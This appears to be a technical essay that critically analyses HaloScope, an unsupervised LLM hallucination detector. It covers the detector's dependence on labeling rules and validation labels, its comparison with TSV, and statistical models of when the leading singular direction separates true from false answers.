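| Perplexity | 56.77 | 42.62 |
| Lexical similarity | 55.69 | 67.78 |
| EigenScore | 51.93 | 67.31 |

Perplexity has no settings to tune, so only the labels can explain its fall from slightly better than chance to clearly worse. An AUROC of 42.62 means that answers in which the model was more confident are now labeled false more often than the others. This may be because ROUGE-L tends to mark correct answers as false when they are full sentences, if the model also assigns high probability to the words in such sentences. Whatever the cause, a detector's rank on TruthfulQA depends a good deal on the labeling rule.

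With ROUGE-L labels, HaloScope still ranked first, but its lead fell from 11 points to 6. The phrase "the same experimental setup" suggests that the validation answers were relabeled along with the test answers. If so, HaloScope's layer and threshold could have been retuned for ROUGE-L, while perplexity had no settings to tune.

BLEURT and ROUGE-L both compare texts automatically, so agreement between them is limited evidence that a detector finds falsehoods. Park and colleagues relabeled their answers with GPT-4o as a judge. On TruthfulQA, HaloScope's AUROC dropped from 70.6 to 63.3 with LLaMA-3.1-8b and from 81.3 to 63.4 with Qwen-2.5-7b. The supervised probe's AUROC also dropped, by 7.5 points with LLaMA and 14 with Qwen. On SciQ, HaloScope's AUROC dropped 9 points with LLaMA but did not drop with Qwen.

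Embeddings seem to predict BLEURT's labels on TruthfulQA more easily than a judge's. If the judge's labels are more accurate than BLEURT's, as judge labels were than ROUGE-L's when compared with human labels, then some of HaloScope's success on this dataset came from predicting which answers BLEURT scores highly rather than which are true. Neither paper relabels the LLaMA-2 answers behind the 78.64 with a judge, so the size of the effect on that result is unknown.

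### Other datasets and other tasks

To test whether the hallucination subspace still works when users ask about new subjects, Du and colleagues computed the singular directions on one dataset and used them to score answers from another. HaloScope scored 76.26 on TruthfulQA with directions from TriviaQA. This is 2.4 points lower than with TruthfulQA's own directions, a difference that is again within the noise.

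This result supports the method, because directions that only reflected the topics of TriviaQA should not have worked so well. But the test is easier than it sounds, because only the directions came from TriviaQA. The classifier still trained on TruthfulQA answers, with pseudo-labels based on those directions. The two datasets also use the same prompt, with no passage, and a direction related to the form of the answer could transfer as well as one related to truth.

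Applying a trained detector to a new dataset is harder. Du and colleagues acknowledge that a drastic shift between the unlabeled data and the test data still affects HaloScope, and they suggest that future work look for a more robust way to train the classifier.

The original experiments also included two tasks that are not question answering. In the first, a language model had written articles about particular concepts from WikiBio, a biography dataset, and the detector evaluated each sentence. In the second, LLaMA-2-7b summarized documents from a hallucination benchmark called HaluEval. Each task had a 3:1 split between unlabeled and test data.

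| Detector | Text continuation (1,908 sentences) | Summarization (1,000 documents) |
|---|---|---|
| HaloScope | 79.37 | 75.84 |
| SelfCheckGPT | 73.23 | 69.91 |
| Semantic entropy | 69.88 | 60.15 |

A version of contrast-consistent search came closest, 2.6 and 4.5 points behind HaloScope. With 477 test sentences and 250 test summaries, the standard errors are about 2 and 3 points, so either lead could be due to chance. The scores suggest that HaloScope can work on longer texts, though summaries are awkward to label because a single label has to cover many claims.

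### What the 100 labeled questions decide

Du and colleagues used 100 labeled validation questions to choose the layer, the number of directions k and the threshold T. They don't list the combinations they tried, but 32 layers, ten values of k and nine thresholds, for example, would give 2,880.

HaloScope learns from unlabeled data in the sense that the labels never enter the classifier's training loss. But it does use labels to choose among many possible detectors, some of which are poor. The layer experiments showed that on some datasets, a bad choice of layer can reduce performance by more than HaloScope's lead over its best competitor.

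The choice of layer can also set the direction of the score unintentionally. Suppose that false answers have high membership scores at layer 12, while true answers have high scores at layer 25. HaloScope's rule gives high scores the pseudo-label "hallucinated" in both cases. On the validation questions, the detector from layer 12 might have an AUROC of 0.7 and the one from layer 25 an AUROC of 0.3, so the researcher keeps layer 12. The researcher has then used the validation labels to select a layer where high scores happen to indicate false answers. In their later re-implementation, Li and colleagues explicitly choose the direction of the score by its AUROC on training labels.

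A sample of 100 is large enough to reject a layer like that, but too small to distinguish between layers with similar scores. By the same formula as before, an AUROC of 0.78 on 100 balanced answers has a standard error of nearly 5 points. If two layers differ by 2 points, the choice between them is close to random, which may explain some of the uneven results with different sample sizes.

HaloScope is therefore more accurately called lightly supervised than unsupervised. According to the abstract, the framework needs no extra data collection or human annotations. That was true in these experiments because BLEURT could compare each validation answer with a reference. A company with questions that nobody has answered would need people to label 100 answers. This is not a lot of work, since Azaria and Mitchell had three people check more than twice as many sentences, but the company would have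 to repeat it for every new model, and perhaps for every new kind of question, because the best settings may change.

Someone using HaloScope without any labels would have to fix a middle layer and a value of k in advance, guess the hallucination rate to set T, and assume that high scores mean hallucination. Du and colleagues don't report how well it works under those conditions.

### Could the 100 labels do the job alone?

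The fairest baseline for HaloScope would be a probe trained directly on the same 100 labeled answers, since any advantage HaloScope had would then have to come from the unlabeled answers. The original paper doesn't include this baseline, and no later study seems to have run exactly this comparison.

The detector that Park and colleagues built, called TSV (Truthfulness Separator Vector), comes closest. It needs only 32 labeled answers for TruthfulQA and 64 for each of the other datasets. Once the model has written an answer, TSV runs the question and answer through it again and adds a learned vector v to the hidden state h of every token at one intermediate layer:

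h ← h + λv

Here λ controls the strength of the change, and v is trained to move the final embeddings of true and false answers apart. Adding the same vector to both does not separate them at that layer, but the later layers can separate them because they are nonlinear and respond differently to different inputs.

TSV keeps one reference vector, or prototype, for each class, μ_true and μ_hal. If r is the final layer's last-token embedding, scaled to length 1, the estimated probability that the answer is truthful is

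p = exp(κ μ_true·r) / [exp(κ μ_true·r) + exp(κ μ_hal·r)]

with κ = 10. After training on the labeled answers, TSV assigns pseudo-labels to the unlabeled ones, adds the 128 it is most confident about and trains again. Park and colleagues measured each stage with LLaMA-3.1-8b:

| Detector | TruthfulQA | TriviaQA | SciQ | NQ Open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaloScope | 70.6 | 76.2 | 76.1 | 62.7 |
| TSV, labeled answers only | 80.9 | 80.8 | 82.0 | 71.2 |
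| TSV, labeled and unlabeled answers | 84.2 | 84.0 | 85.8 | 76.1 |
| Prototypes only, without v | 52.2 | 50.8 | 54.1 | 50.8 |

Trained on only the few labeled answers, TSV beat HaloScope by 5 to 10 points, so in this setting a small number of labels helped more than a large unlabeled collection. Adding the unlabeled answers improved TSV by another 3 to 5 points. TSV used more than 32 labels in total, because Park and colleagues also used 100 labeled validation questions to choose the layer and other settings. HaloScope used the same validation set.

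In the last row of the table, prototypes without the steering vector did hardly better than chance. The training settings suggest that this happened because the prototypes were still mostly random, not because a few labels are useless without steering. The prototypes start as random vectors, and each update keeps 99% of the old prototype and mixes in 1% of the average embedding for its class. With 32 labeled answers and batches of 128, there is one update per pass, so 20 in the first stage. Assuming the random vectors start at length 1 or more and the comparison used the standard settings, the labeled answers contribute at most about a fifth as much to each prototype as the random start does. The steering vector can make up for this by moving the embeddings towards the prototypes, wherever they are. Without it, the score is mostly a projection onto a random direction. An ordinary probe, such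 as logistic regression on a middle layer, might do much better with the same labels, so this result is not good evidence that HaloScope would outperform a probe trained on 100 labels.

*Role-Break in Attention Heads* (2026) reports similar results for a different kind of model, LLaVA-1.5-7B, which takes images as well as text. It detects hallucinations with a linear probe on features of the model's attention heads. Trained on 50 faithful and 50 hallucinated tokens, the probe had an AUROC of 93.6, and training on 500 of each raised this only to 95.6. The test used POPE, a benchmark about which objects appear in an image, and the features were designed for detecting hallucinations, so these scores are little evidence of how well a probe would do on trivia questions. The small gain from more labels still suggests that 100 is a reasonable number for training a simple probe.

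## When does the leading direction separate true from false answers?

Du and colleagues illustrate their method with a sketch in which false answers lie farther from the centre than true ones. They don't say how large the difference must be for the leading direction to pick it up, or how common false answers can be before the rule fails. Both limits can be calculated from a simple statistical model. The calculations below are new except where a source is named.

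### How much variance does truth add?

Suppose truthful embeddings have mean μ_T and hallucinated embeddings have mean μ_H, and let δ = μ_H − μ_T. Suppose also that both groups have the same covariance matrix W, which includes all the variation within each group, such as differences in topic and length.

The average of the whole collection is (1 − π)μ_T + πμ_H. After centring, the truthful group has its mean at −πδ and the hallucinated group at (1 − π)δ. The distance between the two means adds

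(1 − π)π² δδᵀ + π(1 − π)² δδᵀ = π(1 − π) δδᵀ

to the covariance, so the total covariance is

C = W + π(1 − π) δδᵀ.

The leading direction is the one along which C has the most variance. It points exactly along δ if δ is an eigenvector of W and the variance along δ, including the added π(1 − π)‖δ‖², exceeds the variance along every other eigenvector. The first condition is necessary because Cδ = Wδ + π(1 − π)‖δ‖²δ is a multiple of δ only if Wδ is.

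If the within-group variance along δ is 1, the two means are 2 apart and π = 0.3, the total variance along δ is 1 + 0.21 × 4 = 1.84. If some unrelated direction, such as answer length, has a variance of 3, it becomes the leading direction, and projecting onto it separates true from false answers no better than chance. A supervised probe that used δ would have an AUROC of Φ(2/√2) = 0.92, where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x.

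In this example, δ would be the leading direction only if the gap between the means exceeded 3.1. At that distance, a supervised probe would already separate true from false answers almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.985.

Statisticians have long known about this problem. *Large-Sample Properties of Blind Estimation of the Linear Discriminant Using Projection Pursuit* (Radojičić, Nordhausen and Virta, 2021) studies how to find the best separating direction between two groups without labels. It leaves principal component analysis out of its main comparison because the method is unreliable for this purpose. Its example is an extreme version of the one above, in which nearly all the within-group variation is perpendicular to δ and the two means project to the same point on the leading direction. *Mixture-Models* (2024), a paper about a software library for clustering, repeats a similar warning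 from Chang (1983).

Rescaling the embeddings doesn't solve the problem. Whitening gives the data a variance of 1 in every direction, so nuisance directions no longer have an advantage. According to *Isotropic PCA and Affine-Invariant Clustering* (2008), the line joining the means of two whitened groups is the best direction for separating them. But whitening also leaves no leading direction, so the singular values can't help identify that line.

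### Squaring adds a second condition

Now suppose that v₁ does point along δ. HaloScope squares the projection, which is a separate source of error.

Let g be the gap between the means along v₁, in units of the within-group standard deviation, and assume normal distributions. A random hallucinated answer has a projection x_H with mean (1 − π)g, and a random truthful answer has a projection x_T with mean −πg. The AUROC of the squared score is the probability that x_H² is greater than x_T², which is the same as

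(x_H − x_T)(x_H + x_T) > 0.

The difference x_H − x_T has mean g and variance 2. The sum x_H + x_T has mean (1 − 2π)g and variance 2, and it is independent of the difference because both projections have the same variance. The product is positive if both factors are positive or both are negative, so

AUROC = Φ(a)Φ(b) + Φ(−a)Φ(−b), with a = g/√2 and b = (1 − 2π)g/√2.

This is above 0.5 only when b is positive, meaning fewer than half of the answers are false. The table shows the case of a gap of 2.

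| Hallucination rate π | Variance along δ | AUROC, signed projection | AUROC, squared projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.36 | 0.92 | 0.81 |
| 0.3 | 1.84 | 0.92 | 0.68 |
| 0.5 | 2.00 | 0.92 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 1.84 | 0.92 | 0.32 |

At π = 0.5 the two means are equally far from the centre, on opposite sides, so distance from the centre doesn't separate true from false answers. Widening the gap between the means doesn't help. With a gap of 4, the signed projection separates them almost perfectly (0.998). The squared projection reaches 0.87 at π = 0.3 but stays at 0.50 at π = 0.5.

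The two conditions conflict. Squaring works best when false answers are rare, but rare false answers add little variance, so a nuisance direction can more easily become the leading direction. At π = 0.1, any unrelated direction with variance above 1.36 displaces δ.

Squaring the projection also loses information when the leading direction is only partly aligned with δ. If the nuisance direction with variance 3 is slightly correlated with the truth direction within each group (a covariance of 0.5), the leading direction tilts about 20 degrees towards δ. The signed projection would then have an AUROC of 0.61, but the squared projection only 0.51.

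The formula also limits the AUROC of the squared projection onto any single direction. If the signed projection has an AUROC of A, the squared one can't exceed A² + (1 − A)², and it approaches that limit only as π approaches zero. The supervised probe in the original TruthfulQA experiment scored 81, which would limit a squared projection to about 69 if that probe was close to the best possible. HaloScope's finished detector scored 78.64, so either the classifier improved substantially on the scores it learned from, or a simple shift between two equally scattered groups doesn't describe those embeddings.

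### The data cannot show which end is false

In the earlier five-answer example, the squared score has an AUROC of 1 if the lone answer on the right is the only false one, and 0 if it is the only true one. The embeddings and pseudo-labels are the same in both cases.

For any collection of unlabeled answers, exchanging P_true with P_hal and π with 1 − π leaves the mixture unchanged, so a method that uses only the mixture must return the same scores in both cases. If its AUROC is 0.8 in one case, it is 0.2 in the other. More unlabeled answers can't show which case holds, because both produce the same mixture.

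HaloScope's original rule decides whether high scores mean false answers by assuming that false answers are the minority. A small set of labeled answers can also decide this. If the true AUROC is 0.68 and π is 0.3, an estimate from ten labeled answers has a standard error of about 0.20 by the Hanley–McNeil formula used earlier, so the score would look reversed almost one time in five. With 100 labeled answers, the standard error falls to 0.06 and this mistake is very unlikely.

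If false answers are the minority, one could use that fact better by keeping the sign of the projection onto v₁, rather than squaring it, and treating the longer tail as the false end. With the hallucinated end as positive, the third central moment of the projection is π(1 − π)(1 − 2π)g³. This is positive when π is below one half, so the longer tail is on the side of the false answers. In the example with a gap of 2 and π = 0.3, keeping the sign would give an AUROC of 0.92 instead of 0.68, provided the sample was large enough to identify the longer tail correctly.

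Radojičić and colleagues find the direction itself by looking for the projection with the most extreme skewness (asymmetry) or kurtosis (tail heaviness). For two normal groups with the same covariance, either measure finds the best separating direction, W⁻¹δ, however much variance the nuisance directions have. Skewness fails at π = 0.5, where the mixture is symmetric, and kurtosis fails at π of about 0.21 and 0.79, so they also combine the two. None of these measures determines the sign of the direction.

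With a gap of 2 and π = 0.3, the skewness method needs about 19 times as many unlabeled answers as a standard supervised method needs labeled ones, according to the paper's formula for large samples. The sample measures are also not well defined when there are fewer answers than dimensions, so 512 answers with 4,096 numbers each would first need some other dimension reduction.

### What if false answers are only more scattered?

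There may be many more ways for an answer to be false than true, so false answers could have the same average embedding as true ones but vary more around it. Let the standard deviation of the false answers along one direction be r times that of the true ones.

The signed projection is useless here, with an AUROC of 0.5, and squaring is exactly what the detector needs. With normal distributions, the squared projection has

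AUROC = arctan(r) / 90°.

This gives 0.63 for r = 1.5, 0.70 for r = 2 and 0.80 for r = 3. The hallucination rate doesn't appear in the formula, so squaring helps just as much when most answers are false.

The share of false answers, π, still affects which direction comes first. If true answers have a variance of 1 along some direction and false ones have a variance of 4, the total variance at π = 0.3 is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 4 = 1.9, so a nuisance direction with variance 3 still comes first. The method also still assumes that false answers are more scattered than true ones. If true answers were more scattered, perhaps because they contain more specific detail, the ranking of answers would be reversed.

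### How often are the answers false?

In the shift model, HaloScope depends on a low hallucination rate, π. Du and colleagues write that π can be "moderately small" in practice, but they don't report a measured rate for any of their datasets.

Later work gives some idea. Sharma, Sayem and Ibrahim (2026), in *LLM Hallucination Detection via Low-Rank Multilinear Decomposition*, generated ten answers to each question and counted the questions with at least one correct answer. All ten answers to the remaining questions were false, which gives a minimum for the overall rate. These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, labeled with a combination of ROUGE-L and BLEURT:

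| Dataset | Questions | No correct answer in ten | Minimum hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 817 | 151 | 18% |
| TyDiQA-GP | 440 | 138 | 31% |
| TriviaQA | 9,960 | 3,644 | 37% |
| NQ-Open | 3,610 | 3,250 | 90% |

The actual rates are higher, because many of the other questions also received some false answers. *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (Lee, Seo and Lim, 2026) reports a small pilot that used the same model on TruthfulQA. It had 447 factual and 370 hallucinated examples, apparently one answer for each of the 817 questions, which gives a hallucination rate of 45%. At that rate and with a gap of 2, the squared score would have an AUROC of only 0.54.

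These figures don't apply directly to LLaMA-2-7b or OPT-6.7b, which HaloScope's experiments used. Those models are older and probably make more mistakes. In Azaria and Mitchell's test, slightly over half of the factual sentences that OPT-6.7b wrote were false. So it is far from certain that false answers were a minority in HaloScope's experiments.

False answers are clearly the majority for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on NQ-Open, and the shift model predicts a reversed ranking. But in the study by Park and colleagues, HaloScope scored 62.7 and 65.7 on NQ-Open with two similar models. Perhaps the layer chosen using labeled validation answers happened to be one where false answers scored high, or perhaps the false answers were more scattered.

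### Shift or scatter in real embeddings?

HaloScope's plot of membership scores on TyDiQA-GP doesn't show whether the hallucinated answers lie far out on one side or are scattered on both sides. Hallucinated answers have higher scores in the plot, but the scores are squared, so both cases would look the same. A plot of the signed projections would have shown the difference.

Lee and colleagues argue for a shift. They recorded the last-token vectors of LLaMA-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B on ready-made factual and hallucinated responses from TruthfulQA (4,135 examples) and two dialogue datasets, HaluEval-Dialogue (20,000) and FaithDial (5,848). For each of the nine model-dataset pairs, they estimated δ from labeled training examples and tested on held-out ones, using five-fold cross-validation.

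| What the classifier uses | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Position along δ only | 0.834 |
| δ and four other directions | 0.891 |
| All dimensions, plain logistic regression | 0.928 |
| All dimensions, regularized logistic regression | 0.952 |
| All dimensions except δ | 0.499 |

Along δ, the group means were about 1.5 within-group standard deviations apart on average, but δ accounted for less than 3% of the total variance. A method that looks for the largest variance may therefore miss δ.

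The singular directions can contain a lot of information about truth even if the first one is not a good guide to it. On TruthfulQA, a classifier trained with labels had an AUROC of 0.795 using the top five singular directions. It had 0.926 using five directions from partial least squares, a method that also uses the labels to choose its directions. Most of the information missing from the top five singular directions was in the top 100, since classifiers using those averaged 0.929 over all nine combinations.

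The last row of the table is little evidence for a pure shift, because the mathematics nearly guarantees that result. Removing δ gives the two groups the same mean in the training data. Logistic regression then fits best with all its weights at zero, so it ranks new answers at chance. This would happen even if one group were ten times as scattered as the other, because a linear classifier can't use a difference in scatter.

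Lee and colleagues also found that the 20 largest eigenvalues of the two groups' covariance matrices had correlations between 0.96 and 0.98. This doesn't rule out a difference in scatter either, because doubling every eigenvalue in one group would leave the correlation unchanged. A better argument is that a small neural network, which could have used such a difference, never beat regularized logistic regression by more than 0.002. On these ready-made responses, a shift seems to explain nearly everything the classifiers could find.

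HaloScope averaged only 0.606 in this study. The low variance along δ may be one reason, but the study's design also puts a squared score at a disadvantage. If the paired datasets contain about as many false responses as true ones, then under the shift model the AUROC would be near 0.5 even along the right direction. Lee and colleagues note that they tested HaloScope outside its intended setting.

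The bigger problem is that the result may not apply to a model's own answers. In the pilot on TruthfulQA, the direction learned from ready-made responses had an AUROC of 0.477 on answers the model generated. It was also almost perpendicular to the mean difference between true and false generated answers (a cosine of −0.095). The AUROC is stronger evidence than the cosine, because 817 answers are too few to estimate a direction accurately in thousands of dimensions. The pilot doesn't rule out a shift between true and false generated answers, but any shift must point in a different direction.

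For generated answers, there is some evidence of a difference in scatter. Sharma and colleagues compared the covariance of correct and hallucinated answers from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on TyDiQA-GP. They used the highest value of each number over the answer's tokens, not the last-token vector. For each group they computed the effective rank,

r_eff = exp(−Σⱼ pⱼ log pⱼ),

where pⱼ is the share of the group's variance along its j-th axis. If the variance is spread evenly over 100 axes, the effective rank is 100. In the nine middle layers that they studied most closely, the effective rank of the hallucinated answers was 2.0 to 2.2 times that of the correct ones. Part of this was due to the questions, since the ratio fell to between 1.5 and 1.6 when they took one correct and one hallucinated answer to each question.

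So the hallucinated answers varied in more ways, but effective rank uses shares of variance and doesn't measure how far the answers lie from the centre. The leading 64 axes held 65% of the variance of correct answers and 54% of the variance of hallucinated ones. The hallucinated answers therefore varied less than the correct ones along their respective leading axes, unless their total variance was at least 21% higher. HaloScope needs extra variance in the top few directions, which a broader spectrum alone doesn't provide.

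### How many answers does the method need?

The calculations so far use the true covariance, but HaloScope has to estimate it from a sample. On TruthfulQA, 512 centred answers span at most 511 of the 4,096 dimensions, and random noise alone can produce a leading direction.

The spiked covariance model describes this problem. In its basic form, the noise is isotropic, with the same variance in every direction, and a few directions have additional variance. Baik, Ben Arous and Péché found a sharp threshold for the largest eigenvalue in *Phase transition of the largest eigenvalue for non-null complex sample covariance matrices*. Baik and Silverstein, in *Eigenvalues of Large Sample Covariance Matrices of Spiked Population Models*, extended the analysis to real data that need not be normally distributed.

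*Optimal Eigenvalue Shrinkage in the Semicircle Limit* (2022) gives a simple threshold for detecting a special direction. If the noise variance is 1, the variance along that direction must exceed 1 + √(d/N), where d is the number of dimensions and N the number of samples. Below the threshold, the largest sample eigenvalue approaches a value that doesn't depend on the signal, and the leading sample direction becomes nearly perpendicular to the true direction and carries essentially no information about it.

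In the shift model with noise variance s², the direction δ has a variance of s² + π(1 − π)‖δ‖². The condition therefore becomes

π(1 − π)‖δ‖² > s²√(d/N).

With 512 answers and 4,096 dimensions, the square root is √8, or about 2.8. The example with a gap of 2 and π = 0.3 gives only 0.84, and would need more than 5,800 answers to meet the condition. The table applies the condition to the four unlabeled collections in the original experiments, assuming π = 0.3.

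| Collection | Answers | √(d/N) | Smallest usable gap | Supervised AUROC at that gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 512 | 2.83 | 3.67 | 0.995 |
| TyDiQA-GP | 2,672 | 1.24 | 2.43 | 0.96 |
| CoQA | 5,887 | 0.83 | 1.99 | 0.92 |
| TriviaQA | 7,370 | 0.75 | 1.88 | 0.91 |

Passing the threshold is only the start. Paul worked out how closely the sample direction follows the true one, a result that *Notes on asymptotics of sample eigenstructure for spiked covariance models* (2018) extends to data that are not normally distributed. If θ = π(1 − π)‖δ‖²/s² and γ = d/N, the squared cosine of the angle between them approaches

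(1 − γ/θ²) / (1 + γ/θ).

For a gap of 2 and a collection the size of TriviaQA's, this is 0.13, which corresponds to an angle of about 69 degrees. The signed projection onto the sample direction would have an AUROC of about 0.69, and the squared projection would have one of about 0.53.

HaloScope reached an AUROC of 73 on TruthfulQA with only 100 unlabeled answers, although by this standard it should have failed, since the supervised AUROC was 81, not 99.5. This is most likely because real embeddings are far from isotropic. Sharma and colleagues found that 64 of 3,584 directions accounted for more than half of the variance, and that effective ranks in the middle layers averaged about 98 for correct answers and 205 for hallucinated ones.

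Bai and Yao extended the theory to noise with unequal variances, as *Theory of high-dimensional outliers* (2019) recounts. Let α be the total variance along the truth direction, and let λⱼ be the variances of the other directions, all smaller than α. The condition becomes

(1/N) Σⱼ [λⱼ/(α − λⱼ)]² < 1.

Directions with very little variance contribute almost nothing to this sum. Suppose α is still 1.84, 100 other directions have a variance of 1, and the remaining 3,995 have a variance of 0.05. The sum is then about 145, so the truth direction becomes visible with about that many answers instead of 5,800.

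If the variance is concentrated in a few directions, sample size matters much less, but nuisance directions matter more because some of them probably have more variance than the truth direction. A small sample is enough to find those nuisance directions. *A General Framework For Consistency of Principal Component Analysis* (2012) shows that the leading sample direction becomes accurate as d/(Nλ₁) approaches zero, where λ₁ is the variance along that direction. If a difference in topic or format has a very large variance, more data only makes the estimate of the wrong direction more precise.

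### What do extra directions repair?

HaloScope can use the top k directions instead of one, which helps when the truth direction is among the top k by variance but not first. In the example with a nuisance variance of 3 and a truth variance of 1.84, the first direction alone gives an AUROC of 0.50. Using k = 2 with HaloScope's weights raises this to a numerically estimated value of about 0.60. The truth direction alone would give 0.68, so including the nuisance direction still lowers the AUROC by about 0.08.

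The weights make this worse, because with them the nuisance direction contributes about twice as much to the average score as the truth direction. Choosing k with labeled validation answers only sets how many directions the score includes, and the first direction is always included, even if it captures only topic.

Extra directions are much more useful if false answers are more scattered than true ones. If the standard deviation of false answers is 1.5 times that of true answers along every direction used, and the directions are independent and equally important, the AUROC rises from 0.63 with one direction to 0.77 with four and 0.89 with ten. This is because each direction adds evidence about how far an answer lies from the centre. Du and colleagues found that a moderate number of directions worked best on TruthfulQA. That would fit scattered false answers, but also a shift between true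 and false answers along the second or third direction.

If the true and false answers differ by a shift, the AUROC still depends on the hallucination rate π when k is larger. In the example with k = 2, raising π from 0.3 to 0.7 lowers the AUROC from about 0.60 to about 0.40, because the true answers become the minority and lie farther from the centre.

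## What does training on pseudo-labels add to the score?

The last step of HaloScope looks redundant because an answer's pseudo-label depends only on its membership score, which depends only on its embedding. A flexible network with enough data and training would therefore learn the rule behind the labels, "hallucinated if ζ is above T". It would be a slightly worse detector than the score, because a yes-or-no rule loses the ranking within each set. In the earlier example with a gap of 2 between the means and π = 0.3, the squared projection has an AUROC of 0.68. Flagging the top 30% of answers and ignoring their order lowers this to 0.63.

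Yet Du and colleagues found that the classifier did better than direct projection on all four datasets with LLaMA-2-7b. They show this in a plot without discussing the size of the gain, and they credit it to the unlabeled training data and to better generalization. That doesn't explain how a classifier can outperform the rule that labeled its training data.

### When do wrong labels do harm?

Random mistakes in training labels do surprisingly little harm to a ranking. Suppose a fraction a of the answers in the set H are really truthful, a fraction b of those in 𝒯 are really hallucinated, and chance alone decided which ones. If a detector has an AUROC of A on the true labels, its AUROC on the pseudo-labels is

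A′ = ½ + (1 − a − b)(A − ½).

With a = b = 0.3, a detector with a true AUROC of 0.9 scores 0.66 on the pseudo-labels, and one with 0.8 scores 0.62. Both scores are too low, but the better detector still scores higher. Training on the pseudo-labels therefore leads to the right detector despite their errors, though it takes more data.

Mistakes that depend on the embedding are more dangerous. Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016), in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, analyze both kinds with one formula. Let η(x) be the probability that an answer with embedding x is hallucinated. Let ρ₊(x) be the probability that a hallucinated answer at x gets the wrong label, and ρ₋(x) the same for a truthful one. The probability of the label "hallucinated" is then

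η̄(x) = (1 − ρ₊(x)) η(x) + ρ₋(x) (1 − η(x)).

If the two error rates are the same everywhere, η̄ rises with η, so the ranking is preserved. If they vary, the ranking can change. For example, an answer with η = 0.9 in a region where 40% of labels are wrong gets the label "hallucinated" with probability 0.58, while an answer with η = 0.7 in a region where 10% are wrong gets it with probability 0.66. Even a classifier with unlimited data would rank these two answers in the wrong order. Menon and colleagues prove that AUROC is safe for a broad class of errors that are most common in ambiguous cases and rarest in clear ones. Human annotators plausibly make errors like these.

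All of this assumes that ρ₊(x) + ρ₋(x) is below 1 for every x. In HaloScope, the sum is always 1. Above the threshold, every truthful answer gets the wrong label and every hallucinated one gets the right label, so ρ₋ = 1 and ρ₊ = 0. Below the threshold, ρ₋ = 0 and ρ₊ = 1. The formula therefore gives η̄ = 1 above the threshold and η̄ = 0 below it, whatever η is.

Im and Grigas (2023) conclude in *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise* that learning from noisy samples is impossible without clean samples or strong assumptions about the data. HaloScope has a little of both, since it assumes that false answers lie far from the centre and uses 100 labeled validation answers.

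Labels from outside the embedding don't have this problem, even when they are noisy. *Weakly Supervised Distillation of Hallucination Signals into Transformer Representations* (Salehmohamed, Thakkar et al., 2026) trains probes on LLaMA-2-7B's hidden states with labels from a judge model that reads the source passage, the question and the answer. Two answers with nearly the same embedding can then get different labels, and how often each label occurs in a region is evidence about η there.

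### How could the classifier beat its own labels?

Training may stop long before the network has learned the rule. Park and colleagues plot HaloScope's truthfulness scores on TruthfulQA with LLaMA-3.1-8b, and the axis runs only from about 0.45 to 0.55. These scores correspond to outputs g between roughly −0.2 and 0.2, close to the output of 0 that gives a score of 0.5. A network that had fitted its pseudo-labels closely would give scores near 0 or 1.

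Stopping early could help because a half-trained network tends to draw simple boundaries. In the example, the flagged 30% of answers come from both tails of the projection. The right tail holds 53% of them, and about nine in ten of those are false. The left tail holds the rest, nearly all of which are true answers that the rule flagged by mistake. A straight boundary can cut off only one tail. If it cuts off the right tail, the network ranks answers by the signed projection, and the AUROC rises from 0.68 to 0.92.

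The margin is small, though. In a sample of 512 answers, the left tail would hold more of the flagged answers than the right about one time in five, and the boundary could easily end up reversed. If false answers lie on both sides of the true ones, a straight boundary along this direction can't separate the two.

Longer training would test the idea. As the network fits the pseudo-labels better, its AUROC should fall towards that of the threshold rule. The existing runs differ in training length, because TriviaQA's larger collection fills 15 batches and so gives about 750 updates, compared with TruthfulQA's 50.

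The network may also pick up evidence from directions outside the hallucination subspace. In the example, the rule flags 49% of false answers and 22% of true ones. Suppose some other feature z of the embedding is related to truth but, among true answers and among false answers taken separately, has nothing to do with the score. Then

P(flagged | z) = 0.22 + 0.27 × P(false | z).

A classifier whose only input is z can learn the correct ranking by z even though 31% of the pseudo-labels are wrong, because the mistakes look random from z alone.

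Real embeddings can satisfy that condition only approximately. Singular value decomposition makes the projection onto v₁ uncorrelated with the projection onto any perpendicular direction over the whole collection. If true and false generations have different means along both v₁ and a perpendicular direction, the two projections must also be correlated within the groups to cancel the correlation created by the difference in means. HaloScope's network also receives the top directions as input, so it doesn't have to use the others. Removing the top k directions from its input would show how much the rest of the embedding contributes.

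The 100 validation labels could also explain part of the gain. The threshold T doesn't affect the AUROC of a direct projection, but it determines the pseudo-labels the classifier trains on, so trying several thresholds produces several classifiers to choose from using the validation labels. Because the test answers are separate, this choice raises the test score only if some of the classifiers are really better than others, not if one scored higher on validation by luck.

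At π = 0.5, the squared projection in the example is no better than chance, while a straight boundary has an AUROC of either 0.92 or 0.08, depending on random variation in the sample. A few true labels are enough to pick a setting that gives 0.92. The gain would then look like a benefit of training on unlabeled data, even though the true labels supplied the boundary's orientation. A fair test would fix the settings in advance, or at least choose the best layer and k separately for the direct projection.

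Du and colleagues report none of these tests, so the cause of the gain is still unknown. The narrow range of scores makes it unlikely that the classifier merely copies the threshold rule, and a mixture of all three effects is quite possible.

### What happens with a different filter?

The experiment that replaced the membership score with other sources of pseudo-labels gives an indirect measure of what training adds. Du and colleagues also tested each alternative as a detector in its own right, so its AUROC before and after training can be compared. These are the results for LLaMA-2-7b:

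| Source of the pseudo-labels | TruthfulQA, alone | TruthfulQA, after training | TyDiQA-GP, alone | TyDiQA-GP, after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 62.17 | 65.98 | 73.89 | 77.06 |
| SelfCheckGPT | 52.95 | 57.38 | 48.79 | 52.47 |
| Contrast-consistent search, modified | 67.95 | 69.13 | 80.38 | 82.83 |

Training on pseudo-labels raised the score in all six cases, by 1.2 to 4.4 points. Some of this gain may come from tuning, since the trained versions used the validation set and the detectors alone ran with default settings. The trained classifier also needs only one answer, while semantic entropy and SelfCheckGPT need several.

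The gains are smallest for contrast-consistent search, the only one of the three methods that computes its score from embeddings. Semantic entropy and SelfCheckGPT compare sampled answers, which gives the classifier information that is hard to extract from a single embedding. The theory predicts this pattern, but the differences are only one to three points, too small to be strong evidence for it.

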